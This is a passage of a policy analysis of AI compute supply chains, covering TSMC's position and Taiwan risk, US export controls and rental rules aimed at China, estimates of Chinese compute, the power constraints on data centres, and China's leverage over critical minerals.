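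TSMC depends less on Nvidia than Nvidia does on TSMC. TSMC could fill much of its advanced capacity with phone and computer chips if Nvidia disappeared, but Nvidia could not soon find another manufacturer of TSMC's size. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that people in the supply chain heard the company assert its bargaining power more openly in October 2026. Even Elon Musk's planned chip factory, Terafab, may not make him independent of TSMC. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, confirmed talks about using Terafab but insisted that TSMC would have to operate it.

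### What custom chips change

Google designs its own accelerators, called TPUs, with the American company Broadcom. Amazon designs its Trainium chips with help from partners such as Marvell and Alchip. Google and Amazon both rent their chips to other AI developers. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, so a company can build frontier AI without Nvidia. Switching away from Nvidia is still hard for others, because a lot of AI software is written for CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips.

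Custom chips weaken Nvidia's hold on design but don't change the later steps of production. Trainium2 and an earlier TPU use TSMC's 5-nanometre process, the same family that Nvidia uses for its Blackwell chips, and a newer TPU uses the 3-nanometre process. All of these chips need HBM and CoWoS packaging. While memory supply limits chip production, any HBM stack that Google buys is unavailable to Nvidia, so custom chips mostly change who gets the limited supply. They could increase total computing power only if they did more work with each unit of memory. TSMC benefits because more customers compete for its manufacturing capacity. Custom chips offer little to a foreign government worried about American pressure, since Google and Amazon are also subject to American law.

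Intel's EMIB, a rival way of joining processor and memory, challenges TSMC more directly. In 聯合新聞網's *台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026), Wei concedes that competitors offer good terms on some costs but says CoWoS is still customers' first choice. If large designers moved to EMIB, they would no longer depend on TSMC's packaging lines, but most would still buy their processors from TSMC.

### Taiwan

Most of TSMC's advanced factories and packaging lines are in Taiwan, an island that China claims and has not ruled out taking by force. An invasion or a major earthquake could stop production. A blockade could also stop it without damaging the factories, because Taiwan imports nearly all of its energy.

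If China cut off TSMC's output, almost everyone in the supply chain would lose. American designers would have almost nowhere to make their chips, South Korean memory makers would have few places to send their HBM for packaging, and ASML would lose its largest market, which accounted for 32% of its equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026. China would lose the TSMC-made chips that its own electronics companies buy. It could not simply seize the factories and run them, because they need foreign parts, chemicals, software and maintenance. China could therefore stop TSMC's output, but it could not choose who receives it, as the owner of a chokepoint can.

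Some Taiwanese leaders have argued that this shared loss protects the island as a "silicon shield". The protection is weaker in AI than in other industries because American export rules already keep the best accelerators from Chinese developers, so a halt in production would set their American rivals back further. That gives China one less reason to want the factories to keep running, but AI would be only one part of a decision about war, and the damage to China's wider economy would be enormous.

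Stocks of finished AI chips are small. In January 2026 Nvidia held $8.8 billion of finished products, valued at production cost, and Epoch AI attributes 70% to 80% of Nvidia's inventory to AI chips. The four big designers spent about $1 billion a week on chip components in 2025, so Nvidia's stock would have covered six or seven weeks of their combined production that year. If production halted, existing data centres would keep running, so the world's compute would stop growing at first and shrink only later, as chips wore out.

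Other factories could not quickly replace TSMC. They have a tenth of advanced capacity, slightly less than the 12% that the four designers used in 2025, and every phone and computer maker that had lost its supplier would be bidding for it. The designers would also have to rework their chips, which follow TSMC's design rules.

TSMC is building plants abroad. Its second plant in Arizona should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, and a Japanese plant should begin making 3-nanometre chips in 2028. The company is also evaluating sites in Texas. But chips made abroad still depend on Taiwan unless they can also be packaged elsewhere. Over the next few years, TSMC plans 13 new fabrication and packaging plants in Taiwan, compared with five or six overseas.

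## Have export controls on chips held China back?

For four years the United States has tried to keep China from getting the best AI chips. It has authority, directly or through allies, over most of the companies in the chip supply chain, so this is the best real test of whether chips are a chokepoint. So far, Chinese developers have far less compute than their American rivals, but their models remain close behind.

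### Four years of rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued the first rules on 7 October 2022, restricting sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. To reach companies outside the United States, BIS used the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. TSMC's factories use American equipment, so TSMC needs a US licence to sell a restricted chip to a Chinese customer, even if the chip never enters the United States.

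The 2022 rules defined a restricted chip partly by the speed of its links to other chips, so Nvidia sold Chinese customers versions with slower links. In October 2023 BIS replaced link speed with performance density, a chip's processing performance relative to its area. It also extended licence requirements to 43 countries to stop Chinese buyers from getting chips through intermediaries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the controls.

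In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports.

Policy on individual chips also changed direction. In April 2025 Washington began requiring a licence to export the H20 to China. By then, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China had imported almost $18 billion worth, with the computing power of about 220,000 H100s. Washington lifted the restriction in July, but Beijing then restricted H20 imports. In January 2026 the United States began considering applications to sell the H200, a much faster chip. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are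 sold* reports that these sales carry a 25% tariff, and that Beijing discourages them but has made exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls the American signals mixed, because Congress was considering limits on Chinese cloud access to advanced chips just as the government reopened chip sales.

### Closing the rental route

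Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could usually rent one abroad. BIS required a licence only in some cases, such as when the Chinese company bought the chips itself or used more than half of a data centre's computing power, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS released a rule to close this route on 16 November, and it took effect three days later.

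According to National Law Review (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if they know it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if the company is based elsewhere but its ultimate parent is in one of those places.

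TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of 990 × 16 = 15,840, so the threshold of 12,000,000 equals about 758 H100s, which press reports round to 750. That many chips draw about one megawatt in their servers and would need around 14 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ calculations. The threshold is low enough to cover companies that rent chips to serve users as well as those that train large models. The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have allowed a buyer more than twice as much TPP without a licence.

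The rule adds together the chips in "linked data centers", meaning sites that share computing resources or workloads, so that an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting 3,000 chips among six sites. It also applies after delivery. If a data centre in Malaysia bought its chips for local customers and later rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence. Exporters have to ask who a data centre's customers are and who owns those customers, and a refusal to answer is a warning sign that they must resolve before shipping. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers someone else's use of the chips to train or supply models for Chinese companies.

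Separately, exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. Buyers with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Data centres that already provide more than the threshold to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

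The rule also makes it harder for chip factories to clear advanced chips for Chinese designers based on a declaration that the chips fall outside the controls. The effect was immediate. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* cites a Financial Times report that TSMC and Samsung have begun pausing shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and some phone makers.

It is unclear whether BIS has the legal power to do all this. The 2018 Export Control Reform Act covers goods, software and technology. BIS had previously told cloud companies that selling computing capacity fell outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it authority over remote access. The House has passed the bill, but it is not law. WilmerHale points out that BIS's support for the bill suggests the agency did not think it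 already had this power. BIS can reply that it is regulating the use of exported hardware, which is a normal condition on an export licence. That argument is stronger for new shipments than for chips already installed abroad, and WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

Enforcement is uncertain too. BIS (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. About a week later, President Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, a leading advocate of selling chips to China. The rule exempts computing used exclusively to recommend products or content, as in social media feeds, and BIS decides how broadly to interpret that exemption. The rule also doesn't cover data centres inside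 the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips there.

### Where China's compute comes from

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expects China's AI compute to grow from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s in 2026 to 8.8 million at the end of 2027. ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports that 2.8 million of these would be rented abroad and that about 65% of the total would use American-designed chips. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* gives the think tank's estimate for smuggling, another 7%. The forecast predates the November rule. If all the rented and smuggled chips are American designs, subtraction gives the share of legal imports:

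| Channel | H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-designed chips | about 3.1 million | 35% |
| Rented overseas | 2.8 million | 32% |
| Legal imports (the remainder) | about 2.3 million | 26% |
| Smuggled | about 0.6 million | 7% |

These numbers are rough estimates. In April 2026 ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the chips China had bought, made, smuggled and rented, and got about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A companion ChinaTalk article worked backwards from the computing that Chinese models and other software need, and got the same number. The match is only weak support for the estimate, because the second method depends on a guess that 20% of China's chips are working at any moment. With the same workload, 10% would double the answer to 5.6 million, and 30% would cut it to 1.9 million. The article describes that whole range as plausible.

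ChinaTalk estimated in November that rented chips supplied about a fifth of China's compute, but a third of the compute in clusters large enough for frontier training, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites with links to Chinese tenants, 94% is in three data centres in Johor, Malaysia. So few sites should be easy to police, but one company, DayOne, runs two of the three and gets 69% of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance runs some of the world's largest recommendation systems, so a generous reading of the exemption could leave much of this capacity unrestricted.

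Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute at that time, not counting rented chips. This figure combines two estimates. The first, about 530,000, starts with indictments and press investigations of chips that went missing on the way to buyers elsewhere, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scales that total up for undetected cases. The second, about 700,000, multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by their likely sales. The 90% range for the combined estimate is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows whether investigators find 10% or 80% of the trade. The Institute for Progress's 7% comes to about 600,000 at the end of 2027, which would leave room for hardly any smuggling after 2025 if Epoch AI's middle estimate is right.

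Huawei designs the leading Chinese accelerators, called Ascend, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes most of them. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of it for Ascend chips, it could make tens of millions of processors a year. But each accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI identifies as the main limit on Chinese output.

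Epoch AI expects Huawei's total chip output in 2026 to have less than 4% of the computing power of the chips Nvidia ships. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the figure at 5% for 2025, 4% for 2026 and 2% for 2027, even on assumptions generous to Huawei. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will produce only 1% to 2% as much computing power as the United States in 2026. Huawei's output is growing, but Nvidia's is growing faster. Chinese chips can still make up a third of China's own stock, because even a few per cent of Nvidia's output is large compared with what China can import.

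### What happens to a stock that stands still

Export controls stop new chips from reaching China, but the chips already there keep working. How much the controls set China back depends on how fast everyone else is adding chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, to about 20 million H100-equivalents.

Suppose a country has 2 million of those, a 10% share, and gets no more. If the world's stock triples again, to 60 million, the country's share falls to 3.3%. After another tripling, to 180 million, it is 1.1%. So the country keeps a third of its original share after one year and a ninth after two, without losing a chip. More generally, if the country's stock grows by a factor of *g* each year and the world's by a factor of *G*, then after *t* years

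share = starting share × (*g*/*G*)ᵗ

China's stock is growing, which slows the fall in its share. The Institute for Progress forecast that the stock would grow about 1.9-fold in a little over a year. If the world's stock triples in that time, China's share will fall to 64% of its starting level. Chinese officials report faster growth. According to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026), the country's AI computing capacity rose 146%, or 2.46-fold, in the year to September 2026. At that rate, its share would fall only to 82% of its starting level. Growth elsewhere could also slow. If the world's stock only doubled, 1.9-fold growth would keep China's share almost constant.

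A country whose share of the world's AI chips is falling will fall behind its competitors, but its own AI does not get worse. With the chips it already has, it can train next year any model it could train this year, and better ones as algorithms improve. Cutting off new chips therefore does more to keep a rival behind than to deny it any particular capability.

Renting is different because the owner can disconnect the customer. A rule that blocks sales doesn't affect the chips China already has, but losing rented chips immediately reduces the compute it can use. According to ChinaTalk's model, each additional tenth of China's rented compute that a rule on renting stops would delay the growth of its frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The six-month delay in the article's title would require stopping about half of the rented compute. The delay to Chinese AI models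 would probably be shorter than the delay in compute, since their developers can learn from American models.

### Do the controls bind?

Chinese companies behave as though they are short of chips. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the normal price, which buyers would not pay if equally good chips were available legally. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for permission to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Southeast Asia, which would have roughly doubled China's pool of rented chips, but BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs in six leading models that their four Chinese developers had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies can only rent or smuggle.

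Even DeepSeek, which looks like the best counterexample, is not clear evidence that the controls failed. Its cheap and capable models shocked investors in January 2025, but its parent company had bought a large stock of chips before the controls, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Its founder also said in 2023 that he had always wanted as much computing power as possible for larger experiments.

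China could not soon replace American chips with its own. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it an amount of computing power that it could not produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The Institute for Progress calculated that with no exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. Unrestricted H200 sales would shrink that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending mostly on how many China bought. Whether the United States sells one chip model can therefore affect China's supply more than several years of Huawei's growth.

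The strongest evidence against the controls is that the best Chinese models trail American ones by only about six and a half months, even though the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training. Part of the reason is that scarcity pushed Chinese developers to use chips more efficiently. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution described some of their methods in testimony to a congressional committee. DeepSeek and Moonshot, for example, redesigned attention, the calculation with which a model relates each word to the others, so that long texts need much less computing and memory. Beijing is also pooling computing power nationally to get more out of the chips it has, according to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*. But greater efficiency doesn't close the gap in compute, and because most leading Chinese developers publish their models, American companies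 can copy the methods and run them on far more chips.

Critics also argue that the controls create a market for Huawei. A Chinese developer that could buy Nvidia's best chips would have little reason to rewrite its software for Ascend. Several have now done so, and Huawei said in February 2026 that it was outselling Nvidia in China. Lin Feng reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Chan expects the November rule to widen China's gap with American models in the near term but make the country less vulnerable to foreign restrictions in the long run. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the same article, calls 2027 a critical year for learning whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs.

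How much this objection matters depends on what the controls are for. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that they are meant to widen the gap in AI computing, and that critics who judge them by China's progress in chipmaking misunderstand them. That defence works best if the next few years matter much more than the following decade. If they don't, a strong Chinese chip industry would be a lot to accept in exchange for a temporary lead.

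### Controls, money and Beijing's own choices

The controls are one of several reasons for China's shortage of compute. Chan also lists weaker domestic chips and less capital. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Even without controls, the Chinese companies would probably have less compute than the American leaders. The high prices of smuggled chips show that the controls cost Chinese buyers something, but we can't tell from those prices how many chips they would have bought at the normal price.

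Beijing is also responsible for part of the shortage, because it has limited purchases of chips that the United States was willing to sell. It restricted H20 sales when Washington allowed them again in 2025, and it still discourages H200 purchases. Beijing might have limited these purchases anyway, since it wanted its own chip industry before 2022 and Washington had already restricted Huawei in 2019. The American controls gave Chinese leaders a better reason to do so, but nobody can observe how fast Huawei would have grown without the controls.

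The small gap between Chinese and American models could mean that compute matters less than the controls' supporters think, or that Chinese developers make up for missing chips through distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. Moonshot has denied that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. If distillation explains much of the gap, the controls may be limiting China's ability to take the lead much more than its ability to stay close behind.

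The November rule should eventually provide better evidence, because it removes a known source of compute on a known date. Some people already attribute delays to it, but it can explain little of the delay to Zhipu's GLM-5.5, which missed its expected November release. The rule took effect on 19 November, and existing providers have until 17 February to get licences. One source told Reuters that the rule could push GLM-5.5 into the first quarter of 2027 or later, and a person familiar with Moonshot said the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing. American efforts to block distillation were under way at the same time. Lin's sources expect those efforts to slow updates to existing models first, and the loss of rented chips to affect the large pre-training runs behind new flagship models later.

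## Is electricity scarcer than chips, and can anyone control it?

A one-gigawatt AI data centre uses the whole output of a large nuclear reactor, or about as much electricity as 800,000 American homes. The United States has spent four years restricting who can buy chips. Whether anyone could restrict electricity in the same way depends on how scarce it is and on who can refuse to supply it.

### What a data centre needs

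Power is the rate at which electricity flows, measured in gigawatts, and energy is the total over time, measured in terawatt-hours. The United States is not running out of energy. According to official figures collected by Akimitsu, it generated 4,430 terawatt-hours in 2025 and is forecast to need 4,478 in 2027, only about 1% more. Data centres used 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023 and are projected to use between 6.7% and 12% in 2028.

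Developers struggle to get firm power, meaning power available at every hour, at one site and by a particular date. It can come through the grid or directly from a power plant next door. If it comes through the grid, engineers first study whether existing lines and plants can handle the extra load, and the utility may have to build more. New transmission lines can take four to eight years. The site needs transformers to reduce the voltage from hundreds of thousands of volts on long-distance lines to the few hundred that reach the servers, and switchgear, a set of heavy-duty circuit breakers, to isolate faults. The developer also needs permits, such as those for generator exhaust and rainwater runoff. The site can't open until the slowest of these is ready.

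### Signs of scarcity in the United States

Power plants that started running in the first half of 2026 had applied to join the grid a median of 4.8 years earlier, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). The wait was 5.5 years for plants that started in 2025, but typically under two years in 2008. These figures measure the wait for power plants, though people often quote the five-year figure as the wait for data centres. Data centres go through separate studies, which take about two years in PJM, the grid that serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC. In November PJM asked federal regulators to let it study plants and data centres together in 12 months, as The Business Times' *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times* reports.

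Building a private power plant avoids the queue for a grid connection but means joining the queue for gas turbines. Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, reports that GE Vernova was already taking reservations for 2031 in July. Its chief executive expects that by the end of 2027 it will be effectively sold out through 2032, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*. The company expects its average price per kilowatt to be almost 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025 (ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд*). Data-centre operators are only about a fifth of its gas customers, so they compete with utilities around the world.

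Electrical transformers are slow to arrive too. In mid-2025, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated the average wait for a large one at about two and a half years. GE Vernova bought a transformer maker, Prolec, in February 2026 but does not expect its investments there to raise output much until 2028.

PJM also holds auctions to pay power plants in advance for being available. The price was $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024/25, according to The Energy News Beat's *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?*, and the latest auction, for 2028/29, closed at the legal maximum of $325. Even at that price, PJM was 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability standard, and only 525 megawatts of what it bought came from new plants or upgrades (PJM, 2026). PJM cautions that a shortfall means thinner reserves and more risk, but not necessarily blackouts. In its 2025 forecast, data centres account for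 30 of the 32 gigawatts of growth in peak demand between 2024 and 2030, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026).

But forecasts like this may be much too high. PJM planned an emergency purchase of about 6,800 megawatts to fill the gap. After utilities cut their forecasts of large new loads, Jefferies analysts said PJM might need as little as 630 megawatts (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*).

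Texas has the same problem on a larger scale. By August 2026, developers had asked to connect more than 474 gigawatts to a grid whose record demand was a little over 90. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centres seeking connections, and the state's grid operator, ERCOT, paused approvals to switch on any that would draw 75 megawatts or more. In September ERCOT made its first attempt to separate real projects from speculative ones, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. It provisionally put 204 projects, totalling 66.4 gigawatts, in its top tier, and excluded 373 projects, totalling 302.2 gigawatts, from its first group study. The Texas queue is therefore poor evidence of how much power AI needs, but even the top tier amounts to more than two-thirds of the state's record demand.

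### What power costs an AI company

Suppose a site draws one gigawatt all year and pays $60 per megawatt-hour:

1,000 megawatts × 8,760 hours × $60 = $526 million a year

If the site cost $40 billion, including chips, and the owner writes it off over five years, depreciation adds $8 billion a year. Electricity is then about 6% of the combined cost.

The $40 billion figure is reasonable. *AI infrastructure supply and demand* (2026), a review of what 42 companies told investors, gives revenue of $25 billion per gigawatt for Nvidia's Blackwell chips and $40 billion for the next generation, which appear to be Nvidia's sales per gigawatt of data centre. TeraWulf, which builds data centres and leases them to AI companies, spends $8 million to $10 million a megawatt excluding chips, or about $9 billion a gigawatt. Adding the two gives about $34 billion per gigawatt for a Blackwell site and $49 billion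 for the next generation.

Five years is a common assumption for servers but too short for buildings, which Microsoft now writes off over 25 years. The $60 is the least certain number, because a new private gas plant may cost more. Changing the assumptions gives:

| Assumption | Site cost per year | Electricity per year | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $8.0 billion | $0.53 billion | 6% |
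| $9 billion of the site lasts 25 years | $6.6 billion | $0.53 billion | 7% |
| Next-generation chips ($49 billion site) | $9.8 billion | $0.53 billion | 5% |
| Power at $120 | $8.0 billion | $1.05 billion | 12% |
| Older chips ($27 billion site), power at $120 | $5.4 billion | $1.05 billion | 16% |

These figures exclude interest and staff costs, which would make electricity's share even smaller. Running the site below full power would cut the electricity bill but not the write-off.

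AI companies can outbid almost anyone for electricity because it is a small share of their costs. Doubling the price of power raises the total cost in the starting example by about 6%, but the same increase could close an aluminium smelter, where electricity is typically about a third of costs. AI companies also earn far more from each unit of power. Nebius, which rents out AI computing, signs contracts worth $20 million to $25 million a megawatt per year, or at least $2,280 per megawatt-hour. Microsoft pays another provider, IREN, much less, at $9.7 billion for 200 megawatts over five years, or $9.7 million a megawatt per year. Even at that rate, a provider whose site costs $8 million a megawatt per year could pay about $190 per megawatt-hour for electricity, before interest and staff.

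Delay costs much more than expensive power. If a finished $40 billion site stands idle for a year, its owner loses $8 billion in write-offs, enough to buy 15 years of electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour. Developers therefore take whichever power they can get first. PJM's high capacity prices have pushed up household bills, but the latest price would add only about $119 million a year to the costs of a one-gigawatt site.

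Even a rich developer cannot buy a transmission line that doesn't exist, and voters object when data centres raise their electricity bills. The US Energy Department has told federal regulators that large users, "not American households", must pay for the power plants their projects need.

### Are chips waiting for power?

Supermicro, which builds AI servers, said in August 2026 that its quarterly revenue was lower than expected partly because customers had delays with power, cooling and networking. Microsoft has added a warning about power availability to its annual filing. CoreWeave, which rents out chips, had 1.5 gigawatts running in August out of 4.2 under contract, though some of that gap is sites that were not expected to be finished yet.

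Other evidence suggests that few chips are idle. IREN's management said in May that no GPUs (the chips that do most AI work) were sitting unused in the market, and Oracle reports that 97.5% of its GPUs are in use. But a provider's utilisation rate normally counts only chips that are already connected, and nobody publishes a count of chips still in boxes. Still, all six memory and storage companies in the review had sold out their supply, and the review concludes that memory is the binding constraint now and electricity will be from 2027.

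That forecast is plausible but not certain. The usual argument for it compares growth rates. For example, a calculator for the Stanford course MS&E 435 assumes that chip production grows 45% a year and power for data centres 15%, and so identifies energy as the bottleneck. Its makers call it a "pedagogical toy". Comparing growth rates alone is flawed because the slowest-growing input limits output only once its spare capacity has run out, so the starting level matters as much as the growth rate.

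A memory shortage limits the number of accelerators worldwide, whereas a power shortage delays particular sites, and the owner can often send the chips somewhere else. Power would limit AI as a whole only if all the powered sites together could not run the chips that factories make, and developers have several ways to prevent that.

One option is to generate power on site. *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) finds that the Texas projects actually being built tend to have their own power and a committed customer. One example is the plant Chevron is building for Microsoft, which has no grid connection. Large-scale on-site generation can grow only as fast as manufacturers can deliver turbines. GE Vernova has a contract for almost 8 gigawatts at a single SoftBank site in Ohio, but most of the equipment will not ship until 2028 and 2029.

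Another option is for data centres to use less power when demand peaks. Grids need enough plants to meet the few hours of highest demand, so they have spare capacity for most of the year. A one-gigawatt site that shut down for 1% of the year, about 88 hours, would incur around $80 million of depreciation while idle, a small loss if it let the site open a year earlier. PJM's board proposed rules in July for cutting data centres' power when supply is short (Howland (2026), in *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data center curtailment plans*), and Texas law already requires large new users to accept such cuts in an emergency. Batteries could keep the chips running during the cuts. Four hours of backup for one gigawatt takes 4 gigawatt-hours of storage, which at an assumed $250 per kilowatt-hour costs $1 billion, a fortieth of the cost of the site.

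### Power in China and the Gulf

China has the opposite problem from the United States. Its electricity use grew by more than 600 terawatt-hours in 2024, according to its National Energy Administration, more than American generation grew in the five years to 2025. It added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity that year, compared with roughly 50 in the United States. These capacity figures overstate China's lead, because most of the new capacity was solar and wind, which on average produce well below their maximum. But its coal and gas plants ran for only about half the hours in the year, so it also had firm capacity in reserve.

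AI needs only a small share of China's electricity. The Institute for Progress expects China to have 8.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027. An eight-chip H100 server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so that many chips would need about 11 gigawatts before cooling. Even if Chinese chips needed twice as much power for the same work, China adds many times that much generating capacity every year. Cheap power lets Chinese developers run larger numbers of weaker chips, but only as many as they can make or import.

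The Gulf states have gas, land and money, and they are offering power to American companies that cannot get it quickly at home. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced plans for a campus in Abu Dhabi that could reach 5 gigawatts. Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, also plans several gigawatts. Washington can veto these projects because it licenses exports of the chips. The region is also within reach of Iranian weapons, and *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) uses Iran's drone attacks on data centres as an example of how one state can directly damage another's AI capacity.

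### Who could withhold it?

Texas shows that one official can hold up data centres across a state but have little effect on the industry as a whole. After pausing grid connections in August, Governor Abbott told the state's environmental agency on 21 September to stop issuing permits for data centres as well. Opposition had been growing all year in both parties, mostly over water, pollution and grid reliability, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. On 3 November Abbott lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January and had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators pass new laws. The agency resumed issuing permits on 16 November, and one of the first appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project (FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*). As of 28 November,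 there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted the pause on connections.

Meanwhile, work continued on one of the country's biggest AI sites, in Abilene, Texas. Oracle said in September that six of its eight buildings were ready, which Epoch AI converts to a combined 618 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the last two came online around 1 November, though Oracle has not confirmed this.

Federal regulators have a veto too. In late September the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved only part of PJM's plan for emergency power, because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed the purchase (Howland (2026), in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). Power plant owners have less freedom to withhold supply. When supply is tight, a few large owners could push up the price by holding plants back, so PJM checks whether it could meet demand without them and, if not, limits what they may charge.

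The nearest thing to a chokepoint in electricity is the supply of large gas turbines, because GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of them. A government that controlled all three companies could slow a rival's data centres. But the rival could switch to coal, nuclear, solar power with batteries, or smaller engines, while an EUV machine has no such range of substitutes. China's large share of transformer and battery production is a separate worry.

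Electricity is therefore not concentrated, and mostly not excludable. Keeping one AI company from getting electricity would require every utility, state and country with a suitable site to refuse it. A national government could perhaps force all the utilities on its territory to refuse, but a government with that much authority could simply order the company to stop.

A host country has the most leverage over a developer after a data centre opens. Before construction, the developer can choose among many places. Once it has spent $40 billion, every day without power costs it about $22 million in write-offs, so the host can threaten to cut the power to demand higher taxes or a share of the computing. The developer's best protection is that most of the money went into chips, which it can ship elsewhere if the host and the US government allow it.

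## What leverage does China have through minerals and electrical equipment?

China refines most of the world's gallium, germanium and rare earths (a family of 17 metals with similar chemistry), and it makes a large share of the world's batteries and transformers. Since 2023 Beijing has gradually restricted exports of these metals, mostly in response to American chip controls and tariffs. The restrictions multiplied prices outside China, stopped some car and coating factories, and helped push Washington to back down in the trade war of 2025. They are not known to have interrupted the production of AI chips.

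### Where the materials go

Very little of any of these metals ends up in an accelerator, and most of it goes into the machines that make chips and the equipment around them. In the table below, the gallium share comes from *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), a US Geological Survey (USGS) summary. The heavy rare-earth share is an estimate by the consultancy CRU, quoted in *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇* (王, 2026). The rest are 2023 figures from USGS's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (2026).

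| Material | Use in AI hardware | Possible substitutes | China's share of supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Compact power supplies; lasers for short optical links | Silicon transistors; indium phosphide lasers | 99% of primary output |
| Germanium | Core of optical fibre; thin layers in transistors | Copper cable, over a few metres | 77% of refining |
| Indium | Lasers and detectors for longer optical links | Few at the same speed | 68% of refining |
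| Dysprosium, terbium | Heat-resistant magnets in motors | Weaker magnets, or motors without magnets | About 99% of heavy rare-earth separation |
| Yttrium | Coatings inside chip-etching tools | Few | About 99% of heavy rare-earth separation |
| Cerium | Polishing wafers flat | Other abrasives, for some steps | 68% of rare-earth mining |
| Tungsten | Electrical contacts inside chips | Molybdenum, for some layers | 83% of mining |

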